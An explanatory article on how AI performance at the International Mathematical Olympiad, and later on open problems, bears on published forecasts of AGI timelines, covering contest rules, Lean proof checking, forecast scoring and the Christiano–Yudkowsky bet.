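# AI Results in Mathematics as Tests of AI Timeline Forecasts

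## What are the contest, the problems and the forecasts?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Many people have published dates for when they expect it, but nobody can check those dates yet. Mathematics offers something closer to a test. Between 2021 and 2025, forecasters published probabilities, first for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students, and later for AI solving famous open problems. Several of those questions now have answers. AI systems reached gold-level scores in July 2025, and by November 2026 AI-assisted work included a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

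Someone who correctly predicted the olympiad result may understand where AI is heading, or may have made a lucky guess about one contest. To judge what a correct or failed prediction implies about a person's AGI forecast, readers need some knowledge of what the contest demands, what counts as a proof and how forecasters earn credit.

### The olympiad

The IMO began in Romania in 1959. More than 100 countries now take part, each with up to six contestants, all under 20 and none yet at university. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants sit two papers on consecutive days, each with three problems and a limit of four and a half hours. A solution earns a whole number of points from 0 to 7, so a perfect total is 42. Contestants may bring pens, rulers and compasses, but no books, calculators or computers. They must prove their answers. A correct answer without a proof earns at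 most one point, according to Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The Jury, made up of the team leaders, sets the scores needed for gold, silver and bronze after the marking. Under the regulations, no more than half the contestants should receive medals, unless two thirds of the Jury agree to exceed that limit, and the ratio of gold to silver to bronze should be roughly 1:2:3. If half the contestants win medals in that ratio, one contestant in twelve wins gold. In practice, many contestants tie on the same score, so the Jury has to choose between giving slightly too many medals and slightly too few. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, describes a procedure the Jury adopted in 2015 to discourage leaders from voting to benefit their own students, in which they compare charts of how many medals each option would yield without seeing the corresponding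 scores. His figures show that the Jury gave medals to more than half the contestants every year from 2023 to 2026.

The score needed for gold varies a lot from year to year. The IMO's *Results* lists it as 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. Four perfect solutions are worth 28 points, which was comfortably enough for gold in 2021, one point short in 2024 and only just enough for silver in 2025. The British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025) shows that all three British gold medallists scored exactly 35, with full marks on the first five problems and zero on the sixth, on which nobody on the team scored. The Google and OpenAI systems solved the same five problems, which Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes as "just enough for a gold medal".

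A forecast that AI will win gold is partly a forecast of how well the human contestants will do, because their scores alone set the gold cutoff each year. The problems that are hard for people also differ from those that are hard for AI.

The hardest problems for people are usually 3 and 6, because each day normally runs from an easy problem through a medium one to a hard one. The hard ones can trouble professional mathematicians. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, by the olympiad coach Evan Chen (2025), rates problems from 0 to 60 in steps of five, with 50 as the practical limit for a timed exam. Chen rated the problems on the first day of the 2024 contest 5, 25 and 45, and those on the second day 10, 35 and 40. He stresses that the ratings are only his opinion, and the pattern has exceptions. He rated problems 2 and 3 of the 2017 contest equally hard, at 40, yet contestants averaged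 2.304 points on problem 2 and 0.042 on problem 3. His explanation is that problem 2 took up so much of their time, and that its marking scheme was far too generous. A hard second problem lowers scores on the third because contestants attempt both on the same day. The third problem's position alone also scares some students off, an effect there is no reason to expect in a machine.

The 2024 contest had a good example of the mismatch. Almost no contestant solved problem 6, but AlphaProof, a Google system built to write formal proofs, did. According to Epoch AI, it applied the given property of a function over and over in a long, tedious case-by-case proof. It failed on problem 5, nominally a medium one, which seems to have had no such solution. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described his public disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a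 writer on AI risk, about an AI gold medal. A commenter there who had served on the jury of another olympiad anticipated this kind of mismatch. He thought a dedicated program might have scored 35 on the 2015 paper, well above the 26 needed for gold, while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6.

### Contest problems and open problems

Every contest problem has a known solution before the contest begins. The proposer submits a solution with the problem, and the Jury approves a marking scheme before the contestants see the paper. The organisers' guide to markers for problem 6 in 2024 contained seven different solutions. Contestants therefore know before they start that the statement to be proved is true, that the proof is short enough to write out in an afternoon, and that advanced, competition-level school mathematics is enough to find it.

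Unlike a contest problem, an open research problem may ask for a proof of a false statement. If the statement is true, the proof may need ideas nobody has had yet, or run to hundreds of pages, and the person working on it can't know whether another month will help. Chen reserves 60, the top of his scale, for things like a result whose proof fills a 15-page paper. He calls a theorem as deep as Fermat's last theorem "not rate-able".

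Open problems also vary widely in how much work mathematicians have put into them. Some are open because only a few people have tried them, and only briefly, while the best mathematicians have failed to solve others for generations. "AI solved an open problem" can describe either kind, but a forecaster should update much more on the second.

Proofs of open problems are also harder to check than olympiad answers. Olympiad markers can compare each answer with known solutions, but referees of a new proof have no known solution to compare it with, and they can take months or years to check a long argument. This is a large part of why formal proof matters here.

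### Proofs in prose and proofs in Lean

An ordinary proof leaves out steps that the writer expects a reader who knows the subject to fill in. For example, most mathematicians would just write "clear" to justify the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, the author has to define "even" (a number is even if it equals r + r for some whole number r), take a = r + r and b = s + s, and then derive a + b = (r + s) + (r + s) from rules of arithmetic already in the library. Tools fill in much of this automatically, but every step has to be there. A small program called the kernel checks the steps and rejects the proof if any are missing.

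Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is checking another's work. Lean has had bugs, like any other software. But programmers have written versions of its kernel, the part that checks proofs, in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Unlike a language model, the kernel follows fixed logical rules, which involves no guessing.

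When the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions the author used. That is a strong guarantee, but a narrower one than "the theorem is proved" suggests. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's manual, The Lean Language Reference, separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means. The kernel checks only the proof's validity, so people have to judge what the statement means.

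A Lean proof can mislead readers in two main ways, by leaving a gap or by assuming something convenient. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing step, and a theorem that looks finished may rest on an earlier one that contains it. To guard against this, checkers use Lean to list every axiom behind the result. Three axioms are standard, and any other needs an explanation.

The other way is to prove the wrong statement. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can write a statement that looks like the intended theorem but means something else, and the kernel will accept a correct proof of it. In the manual's strictest procedure, a trusted person writes the statement in a separate file, and a tool called comparator confirms that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement. The manual lists what must still be trusted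 even then, including the soundness of Lean's logic and the absence of human error in the trusted statement. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code, as cases that need protection against being misled as well as against honest mistakes.

There was very little risk that the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis had been tailored to the proof, because people wrote it before a proof existed. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's main shared library of mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that two independent tools matched the new theorem to Mathlib's version.

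A Lean check also doesn't show how much of the work an AI did and how much a person did, or whether anyone understands the argument, and forecasters care about both. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of code, so no one is going to read all of it.

### Who makes the forecasts, and on what terms

Three groups of people often appear in debates about AI timelines. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or so. Domain experts are forecasters chosen for their knowledge of the subject, here usually AI research or AI policy. Company insiders work at the firms that build the leading systems. They see results before the public does, and they have a financial and reputational stake in the technology.

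Generalists have tended to predict that AGI will arrive later than insiders do, often by a decade or more. They disagree partly about the pace of progress and partly about what counts as AGI, which can mean anything from a system that does most office work to one that beats the best professionals in nearly every field.

Forecasting questions carry resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether a question counts as yes or no. Olympiad regulations ban computers from the exam room and so don't define a gold medal for a machine. Whoever writes the question has to define one, including whether the system must work within four and a half hours and who marks the scripts. Epoch AI notes that AlphaProof had several days for its problems in 2024, which contest time limits would rule out however good the proofs were. Yudkowsky had given a probability that an AI would win the IMO Grand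 Challenge, a proposed contest for AI systems, then found that its organisers wanted the system open-sourced before the first day of the olympiad. Christiano's post quotes him restating the forecast as one about whether the technical capability would exist. If a lab won gold with a secret model, that would count as a yes for the restated forecast but not for the original.

### Scoring a forecast

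Once a question has resolved, the commonest measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and anyone who answers 50% gets 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score looks only at the probability q that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

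logarithmic score = −log₂(q)

Lower is again better, and the unit is the bit. Suppose Ana gives an event a 10% chance and Ben gives it 20%.

| | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if it doesn't | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 3.32 | 0.15 |
| Ben (20%) | 0.64 | 0.04 | 2.32 | 0.32 |

Ana and Ben both thought the event unlikely, so both score badly when it happens. Ben scores exactly one bit better because he gave it twice the probability that Ana did. If it had not happened, Ana would have scored only 0.17 bits better. A lower forecast therefore scores slightly better each time an event doesn't happen, but much worse when one does.

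Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Ana believes the chance is b and reports p, her expected Brier score is b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², which is smallest when p = b. The same holds for the logarithmic score. The rules differ more on very small probabilities. If one person said 1% and another 0.1% and the event happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores differ by 3.3 bits, and anyone who said 0% gets an infinite logarithmic penalty. For outcomes that many people thought very unlikely, the choice of rule can therefore determine whether a mistake looks small or very large.

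On a simple Bayesian reading, one bit of evidence means that someone who trusted Ana and Ben equally beforehand should now give Ben twice Ana's weight. Christiano at first applied that rule to his own bet. Commenters objected that it was far too strong for a question on which neither side had spent much effort, and he agreed that it was "unreasonable as a prescription". A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, and a single event can't show whether they do.

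AGI forecasts raise a further difficulty because they are usually given as dates. "My median is 2030" means a 50% chance by 2030, but the chance by 2025 could be 5% for someone with a narrow spread and 25% for someone with a wide one. Scoring a date forecast on a yes/no question therefore requires the whole distribution, which gives the probability that the event happens before the deadline. Converting a probability into a median date requires an assumption about how the chance changes over time. Suppose Ana's 10% and Ben's 20% were both for a four-year window. If the chance per year never changes, Ana's median is about 26 years away and Ben's about 12. If they expect the chance to rise as the technology improves, both medians come sooner, but we can't work out how much sooner from the two percentages alone.

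## Who forecast an olympiad gold medal for AI?

The best-known forecasts of an AI gold medal come from an online argument between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky and from a tournament with 169 participants. Other people made numerical forecasts in markets, surveys and at least one private bet. Much of the later disagreement about who was right stems from how a group of Lean users defined the event in 2019.

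### The IMO Grand Challenge

In September 2019 Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, announced a challenge to build an AI that could win gold at the olympiad. The Lean community discussed it in the chat thread *IMO Grand Challenge* (2019). The organisers set no deadline and did not estimate the probability of success.

The proposed rules of the IMO Grand Challenge would give the AI each problem in Lean and require a Lean proof that the kernel could check within ten minutes. The AI would have the same four and a half hours as the contestants for each set of three problems, with unlimited computing power but no internet. It would earn no partial credit, so it would need four or five complete solutions for gold, depending on that year's cutoff.

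The developers also had to open-source the system and release it before the first day of the olympiad. Joseph Myers explained this deadline in a Lean community (2023) discussion, saying that because the problems are new, entrants who finish coding and training beforehand can't have learned from them. In a Lean community (2025) thread after that year's contest, Eric Wieser doubted that anyone was claiming to have met the conditions, especially the open-source one.

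Daniel Selsam, a founder of the challenge who was then at Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that olympiad problems were the hardest that smart people "can be taught to solve somewhat reliably". The article suggested that the 2020 contest might be the last without an AI competitor. By May 2021, Selsam sounded less hopeful, telling the Lean community (2021) that they were still a long way from being able to even state geometry problems.

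### Early numbers from Metaculus, Steinhardt and Wei

Metaculus is a website that combines the probability estimates of many volunteer forecasters. Its question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* opened in March 2021 and kept the Grand Challenge's open-source condition. In November 2021, Metaculus forecasters estimated about an 8% chance that the Grand Challenge would be met by 2025, and their median date was 2039.

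Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting company, that included AI scores on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with short final answers. A computer can mark those answers without checking any reasoning, so a good score on MATH is much weaker evidence of mathematical ability than a set of olympiad proofs. But MATH gave forecasters a number to track from year to year, which the olympiad didn't in 2021. One year in, progress on MATH had been far faster than the Hypermind forecasters predicted. A commenter pointed this out to traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on Manifold, where people bet with play money.

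Steinhardt also had his doctoral student Alexander Wei forecast AI progress in mathematics up to July 2025. Wei predicted a score of 30% on MATH and thought everyone else was too optimistic. A benchmark score can't be compared directly with the probabilities that other people gave for a gold medal, but someone who expected AI to fail most MATH problems in July 2025 can hardly have expected olympiad gold in the same month. Wei later led OpenAI's olympiad work. He told Scientific American that mathematics is a good proving ground for AI because people agree more easily on whether a proof is correct than on, say, the quality of a poem.

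### The argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for events on which their views of AI progress led to clearly different predictions. Christiano generally expected steady progress that people could see coming. Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps were more likely, and that the future was harder to predict than Christiano believed. The olympiad was one of the few candidates they could find that would resolve soon.

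Christiano first said that the Grand Challenge was "significantly more than 5 years away". Yudkowsky thought that automated theorem proving had much unused potential. The existing algorithms looked odd to him, as if the field still lacked a key idea like the combination of neural networks and tree search behind AlphaGo, the system that beat the best human Go players. He said he wouldn't be surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 and a gold medal in 2024.

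Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, then raised it to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for gold by the end of 2025. When a commenter mentioned the 8% forecast on Metaculus, Yudkowsky said his own was at least 16%. He said he had not studied the problems or the state of the field in any detail.

Christiano then went through the olympiad papers from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive theorem prover would do on each. He judged gold unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in 2011 and 2015. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions are enough for gold. In those years, a machine can fail both of the hardest problems and still win gold if it solves the other four. He doubled his probability of gold to 8% and kept his probability of AI solving the hardest problem at 4%.

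No AI had improved during the week in which he made that change. He had only looked at the exam more carefully.

### The statement of February 2022

Christiano published the final versions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, shortly after OpenAI announced that it had solved some formal olympiad problems. He gave an 8% chance of an AI winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, counting only AIs built before the contest and working under the Grand Challenge's time limits. He summarised the disagreement as his probability being below 8% and Yudkowsky's being above 16%. Yudkowsky's wording was "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which has no open-source condition and a slightly later deadline. After emailing him, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%.

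Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would be able to "solve the single hardest problem" at any of the same four contests. He decided in advance that this would normally mean problem 6, but problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems, but a fixed rule left less room for argument.

Christiano reasoned that machines could already solve some kinds of problem easily, including much of geometry and inequalities in three variables, and that problems 1 and 4 are often close to mechanical even for people. With four contests to try, a system had a fair chance of getting at least one paper that suited it, and he thought this possibility accounted for most of his 8%. But he doubted that a machine could solve the hardest problems, particularly those that need an improvised argument rather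 than a standard method. He put the chance of bronze or silver at perhaps 20%, though he said he had hardly thought about it.

Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, published just before the 2025 contest, found that four full solutions had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years. If each contest had a 30% chance of such a low cutoff, the chance of at least one in four contests would be about 76% (1 − 0.7⁴). Christiano's low forecast therefore mostly reflected doubt that anyone would have a system good enough to take advantage of a low cutoff.

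He also had little past progress to extrapolate from. Investment in theorem proving had been low, so a company could increase spending many times over, and nobody knew how much progress that would produce. He called the forecast "a brute test of a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. That description applies at least as well to Yudkowsky's 16% forecast.

### Commenters who thought 8% was too low

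The most detailed reply came from the former olympiad jury member who had used the 2015 paper to show how a program might win gold without solving problem 6. He thought an AI that could solve most olympiad geometry problems was very likely already possible, and that the main difficulty was translating the text into algebra. On a paper with two geometry problems, that would give 14 points. He also gave AI a more than 50% chance of being able to solve the easiest combinatorics problems by 2024, which would bring the total to 21. Gold would then take only one more problem in algebra or number theory, or two in a year when contestants found the problems easy. He didn't give an overall probability, but his reasoning implied that gold was far more likely than a solution to the hardest problem, and that Christiano's ratio of two to one was much too small.

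Another commenter thought Christiano had the order wrong, and that the "hardest" problem was the easier target. Olympiad juries choose problems that are hard for teenagers, and these may be easy for a machine. Problem 3 in 2005, for example, was an inequality that has a one-line proof in Lean if somebody has already written the right tool. Christiano largely accepted this. He guessed a 10% chance that one of the four hardest problems would be an inequality in three variables, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. The product, 5%, was already above the 4% he had given for all kinds of problems combined. He kept the 4%, having said he wouldn't revise his predictions further.

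Some replies gave less justification. One reader posted 30% and, when asked why, called it "just an intuition". Another believed that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability well above 16%. Christiano agreed that this made him uneasy, but guessed that most AI academics would side with him.

In a Manifold comment before the 2025 contest, Christiano reviewed how he had arrived at his number. He had competed in the 2008 olympiad and thought he had made the classic mistake of "overestimating difficulty for tasks in your domain". He suspected that this bias and a wish to be consistent had kept his final number too low. But he didn't think they were the main explanation, because public progress over the previous four years had also been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

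In the same comment, Christiano said he had meant an AI built before the contest it attempted, which for 2025 meant before 15 July. If developers could keep attempting the 2025 problems until December, he would have said about 10%. A small part of the gap between his forecast and Yudkowsky's therefore came from their different deadlines.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, about half superforecasters and half experts, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions correlated with any particular view of long-term risk.

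Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timeline forecasts with the institute, describes a four-stage process. Participants worked in teams, and each team wrote a rationale summarising its members' arguments. The incentives rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that helped others forecast more accurately. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By that October, anyone who followed Steinhardt's project could have known that progress on MATH was faster than expected.

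Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability, and domain experts 8.6%, to the gold-level olympiad performance that AI achieved in July 2025. The MATH score that AI reached also surprised both groups, who had given it 9.3% and 21.4% respectively. The domain experts' olympiad forecast was close to Christiano's 8% and to the 8% on Metaculus in 2021, but the superforecasters' was less than a third as high.

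The olympiad question was about the year in which an AI would win gold, so those percentages need careful interpretation. On another of the tournament's date questions, about the arrival of advanced AI, participants gave the years by which they thought the chance was 5%, 50% and 95%. If the olympiad question worked the same way, nobody supplied a point as low as 2.3%, and the exact figure depends on how the institute estimated probabilities below 5%. The superforecasters' median is easier to interpret. Secondary accounts give it as 2035, ten years after an AI won gold.

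Not everyone answered every question. Only nine domain experts gave a date for advanced AI, compared with more than thirty superforecasters. If only about nine experts answered the olympiad question too, one or two with unusual views could have moved the experts' 8.6% a lot.

According to the teams' rationales on advanced AI, a few members of one team expected very rapid progress because of the impressive models of the previous year or two. Others pointed out that AI was about 75 years old as an idea and had a history of optimistic predictions that failed. Forecasters who reason from that history will tend to give low probabilities to any big advance within three years, including an olympiad medal.

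Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the specialists nor the generalists had materially changed the other side's views on existential risk. This makes it less surprising that the two groups also finished the tournament with such different olympiad forecasts.

### Markets and a wager

Manifold's market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky disagreement opened when Christiano published his statement, and it gave AI a much higher chance of winning gold than either of them did. One trader reported betting it down from 58% to 40%. He thought 40% was still too high, but he expected the bet to tie up his play money for years. Traders who disagree with a long-running market often have better uses for their money, so a wrong price can last. I am wary of reading Manifold's early 40% as a considered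 forecast by a well-informed crowd.

In 2023 a user of LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had published his statement, bet Michael Vassar $500 that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2026. The terms followed the Metaculus question but dropped the open-source condition. The bettor thought that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. One commenter put the chance at 30–35% for an AI that had never trained on old contest problems. Others thought that restriction was ridiculous, since human contestants spend years practising on those problems.

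The price on Manifold jumped in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced a silver-medal score, and was at one point around 85%. It then fell as 2025 went on without a gold medal, and was at 45% on 12 July, days before the contest. A week later OpenAI announced its result and the price rose to 93%. The market eventually resolved yes, with Christiano's agreement.

A separate market, Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, covered only the 2025 contest. Its rules allowed proofs in ordinary language or Lean, applied the contestants' time limits and required a reliable report within a month. The market's probability was 69% after 142 people had traded and 52% after 216 had. One trader noticed that real-money markets were at about 30% while Manifold was at 70%. Another replied that those markets were probably about open-source AI, in which case the two figures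 didn't conflict.

The traders on that market had reason for doubt because in spring 2025 leading language models scored below 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, which helps to select the American team. One trader attributed the low scores to training mostly on problems with short answers, where a model can take shortcuts that would ruin a proof. But Google's Gemini 2.5 soon scored about 25% on the same exam. Another trader suspected that this improvement was partly because the problems had been public for two weeks by then.

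On Metaculus, the median date for an open-source gold medal had moved earlier, to 7 April 2026, by the end of February 2025. By 4 July it had slipped to 21 June 2026, according to the forecasts shown beside Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023). Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad*, which had no open-source condition, had a median of 21 November 2025 in March, from only 15 forecasters, and of 10 January 2026 by 4 July. The olympiad takes place once a year, so a median in November or January mostly means that forecasters were unsure whether an LLM would win gold in July 2025. They became slightly more pessimistic just before the contest, as Manifold's traders did.

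The open-source question stayed open after the July results. In October 2025 Metaculus still had a median of 12 June 2026 for it.

The table gives a median date where the forecasters predicted a date, and a predicted score for Wei.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Probability or other forecast | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei | 2021 | AI's score on MATH | Score of 30% | July 2025 |
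| Metaculus forecasters | November 2021 | Grand Challenge met | About 8%; median 2039 | By 2025 |
| Christiano | November 2021 | Gold medal, first estimate | Below 4% | End of 2025 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | Gold medal | 8% | Contests of 2022–2025 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | Hardest problem solved | 4% | Contests of 2022–2025 |
| Yudkowsky | November 2021, restated February 2022 | Technical capability for gold | At least 16% | End of 2025 |
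| Manifold traders | February 2022 | Gold medal, on the terms of the bet | 58%, then 40% | End of 2025 |
| XPT superforecasters | October 2022 | Gold medal | 2.3%; median 2035 | July 2025 |
| XPT domain experts | October 2022 | Gold medal | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| LessWrong bettor | 2023 | Gold medal | 500 dollars on yes | By 2026 |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | Gold medal for an open-source AI | Median April 2026 | Open-ended |
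| Metaculus | July 2025 | Gold medal for a publicly available language model | Median January 2026 | Open-ended |
| Manifold | Before the July 2025 contest | Gold medal at the 2025 contest | 69%, later 52% | August 2025 |
| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | Gold medal, on the terms of the bet | 45% | End of 2025 |

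## What did AI systems score, and did it meet the terms?

AI came within one point of a gold score at the International Mathematical Olympiad a year before Manifold's traders put the chance of gold at 45%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold score, and Christiano accepted that he had lost. Other questions about the contest had stricter terms, and an unreleased model did not qualify for some of them.

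### One point short in 2024

Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the 2024 problems. According to *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (Google DeepMind, 2024), the systems solved four of the six problems perfectly, for 28 points. AlphaProof solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4, the only geometry problem. Neither system solved problems 3 and 5, which were both in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The cutoff for gold was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

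The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked the answers under the IMO's scoring rules. Gowers holds the Fields Medal, and Myers chaired the committee that selected that year's problems. The marking was therefore strict, but the other conditions were much easier than in the exam room. People translated the problems into formal languages by hand, using Lean for AlphaProof. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved problem 4 in 19 seconds, while AlphaProof took up to three days on its problems. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, on variations of the problems that it generated itself.

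Google scored one point below the gold cutoff of 29, but one more point would not have won Yudkowsky the bet. AlphaProof had exceeded the time limit, and because the bet allowed no partial credit, a machine needed five complete solutions to reach the cutoff.

### Gold scores in 2025

Contestants sat the 2025 Olympiad exams in Australia on 15 and 16 July. Alexander Wei, whose forecast of AI's MATH score had been so low, announced OpenAI's result on 19 July. Willison (2025) quotes him in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* as saying that an experimental language model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. It worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access.

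The model solved problems 1 to 5 and offered no solution to problem 6. OpenAI arranged the marking itself, using three former IMO medallists who marked each proof independently and settled the scores only when all three agreed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said that the IMO had invited the company about two months earlier to enter a version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language option.

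Google's announcement followed on 21 July. In *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported that a version of the Gemini language model had solved the same five problems for the same 35 points. It too worked from the official problem statements in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit. In his note on the result, Willison reported that Gemini also had no tools or internet access.

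IMO coordinators graded Gemini's answers by the same criteria they use for contestants. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, publicly confirmed the score and said the graders had found most of the proofs easy to follow. But the IMO checked only the answers and did not validate the model or the process that produced them. Google says it gave Gemini access to a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. Contestants also study old solutions, but they can't take notes into the exam.

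We therefore have better evidence that Google's proofs were correct than that OpenAI's were. We have only each company's word that its system kept to the time limits and had no outside help.

The mathematician Terence Tao explained why such details matter. He imagined a team leader who gives students several days instead of a few hours, lets them work together, and submits only the best of their six answers. If none is good enough, the leader quietly withdraws the team. Students who might not always win bronze under normal conditions could then reliably win gold. Tao said he wouldn't comment on self-reported results unless the company had disclosed its method before the contest, and that he wasn't singling out any one result.

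Some AI labs may have tried the problems, done badly and not said so, since they had no duty to report their results. Unreported failures matter a lot when comparing one lab with another, or a model with a contestant, but much less when judging a forecast that some AI would win gold, because one genuine success is enough to fulfill it.

Neither model was publicly available at the time. Google planned to give a version to selected testers, including mathematicians, and then to paying subscribers. OpenAI said it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months. Epoch AI reported that Harmonic, a smaller company, solved the same five problems with formal proofs.

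About a tenth of the contestants won gold medals, and five of them had perfect scores, according to Dawn (2025).

### Publicly available models on the same problems

MathArena, a project that tests language models on new competition problems, gave the 2025 paper to models released before the contest. The best was Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Epoch AI, it solved problem 3 and earned substantial partial credit on problems 4 and 5 when given four attempts. In each attempt, the model wrote 32 candidate solutions and judged them against each other in a knockout tournament. No public model solved problem 1, the easiest for people. xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%, or five points out of 42.

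Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) covered this kind of model. Its creator resolved it as no on 29 July, citing MathArena. A trader objected that researchers had just claimed a gold-level result with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using careful prompting and no extra training. The creator replied that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled one solution 20 times. Anyone who writes a prompt after the solutions are public can also reveal information about them, even unintentionally.

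The creator said that if the same prompt and models also won gold or came close on the 2026 problems, everyone who had bet on yes would receive twice what they would have won. Epoch AI noted that nobody had independently verified the claim or registered the method in advance, but thought it fitted other signs that extra computing time could take public models much of the way to gold. Resolving the question as no still seems right, because the question was about problems the AI had no information about, and by late July the solutions were widely available online.

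### Perfect scores in 2026

The 2026 olympiad in Shanghai had a record 666 contestants from a record 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026). AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each said its model had scored 100% on the problems.

In a statement quoted in The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu said that no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under "the IMO's official judging process". That implies that the IMO's own markers graded its model's answers, but the company's account is weaker evidence than the IMO president's confirmation of Google's score in 2025. Huawei's perfect score is also a company claim.

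Seven contestants, including two Americans and one Briton, scored 42, according to the official scoreboard cited by NDTV. The cutoff for gold was 29 again. Kevin Wai won gold with exactly 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). He had four complete solutions, one point on problem 6 and none on problem 3. Google's systems also had four complete solutions in 2024, but they finished with silver because they earned no partial credit on the other two problems.

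### The terms of the bet

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in a comment on Manifold how he would decide whether he had lost. An unreleased model would count, because he required only a credible public announcement. He expected any company that tried the problems to grade its own answers, and he would accept its conclusion if it looked defensible. He didn't want to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven.

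This last concession mattered for OpenAI, which scored exactly the 35 points needed for gold. If a strict marker had taken one point off one proof, it would have missed gold. Google also scored exactly 35, but official markers had awarded its score.

The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or any formal language. It could generate many candidates, but it had to choose one for each problem to be marked. If a company wouldn't disclose the running time, and the AI's design seemed to benefit from very large amounts of computing, Christiano would assume the AI had exceeded the contest's time limit.

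He would count an AI as "built before" the contest only if the software was written, the computers were in place and the exact version of the system was chosen before anyone saw the problems. A company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the best one, but it could run a hundred approaches at once if they shared its computing power and an automatic rule picked the winner. These conditions are hard to check from outside, so he planned to trust any attempt made within a week of the contest unless there were clear signs of later adjustment. OpenAI announced its score three days after the second paper and Google five days after, so both attempts fell within the week.

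Some traders had argued that a new model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, if it had not been trained on them. Christiano replied, in a comment preserved on another copy of the Manifold page, that he would count only results on the 2025 contest from systems built before it. This rule removed most of the risk that an AI had learned the answers during training.

By the companies' accounts, both results met these terms. When OpenAI announced its score, one commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought it didn't yet count for the bet, though it looked close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it satisfied Yudkowsky's wording, which was about whether the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. According to a later comment, the Manifold question resolved as yes, "with Paul confirming". Manifold's rules required an acknowledgement from only one of the two men,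 and Christiano, who stood to lose, gave it.

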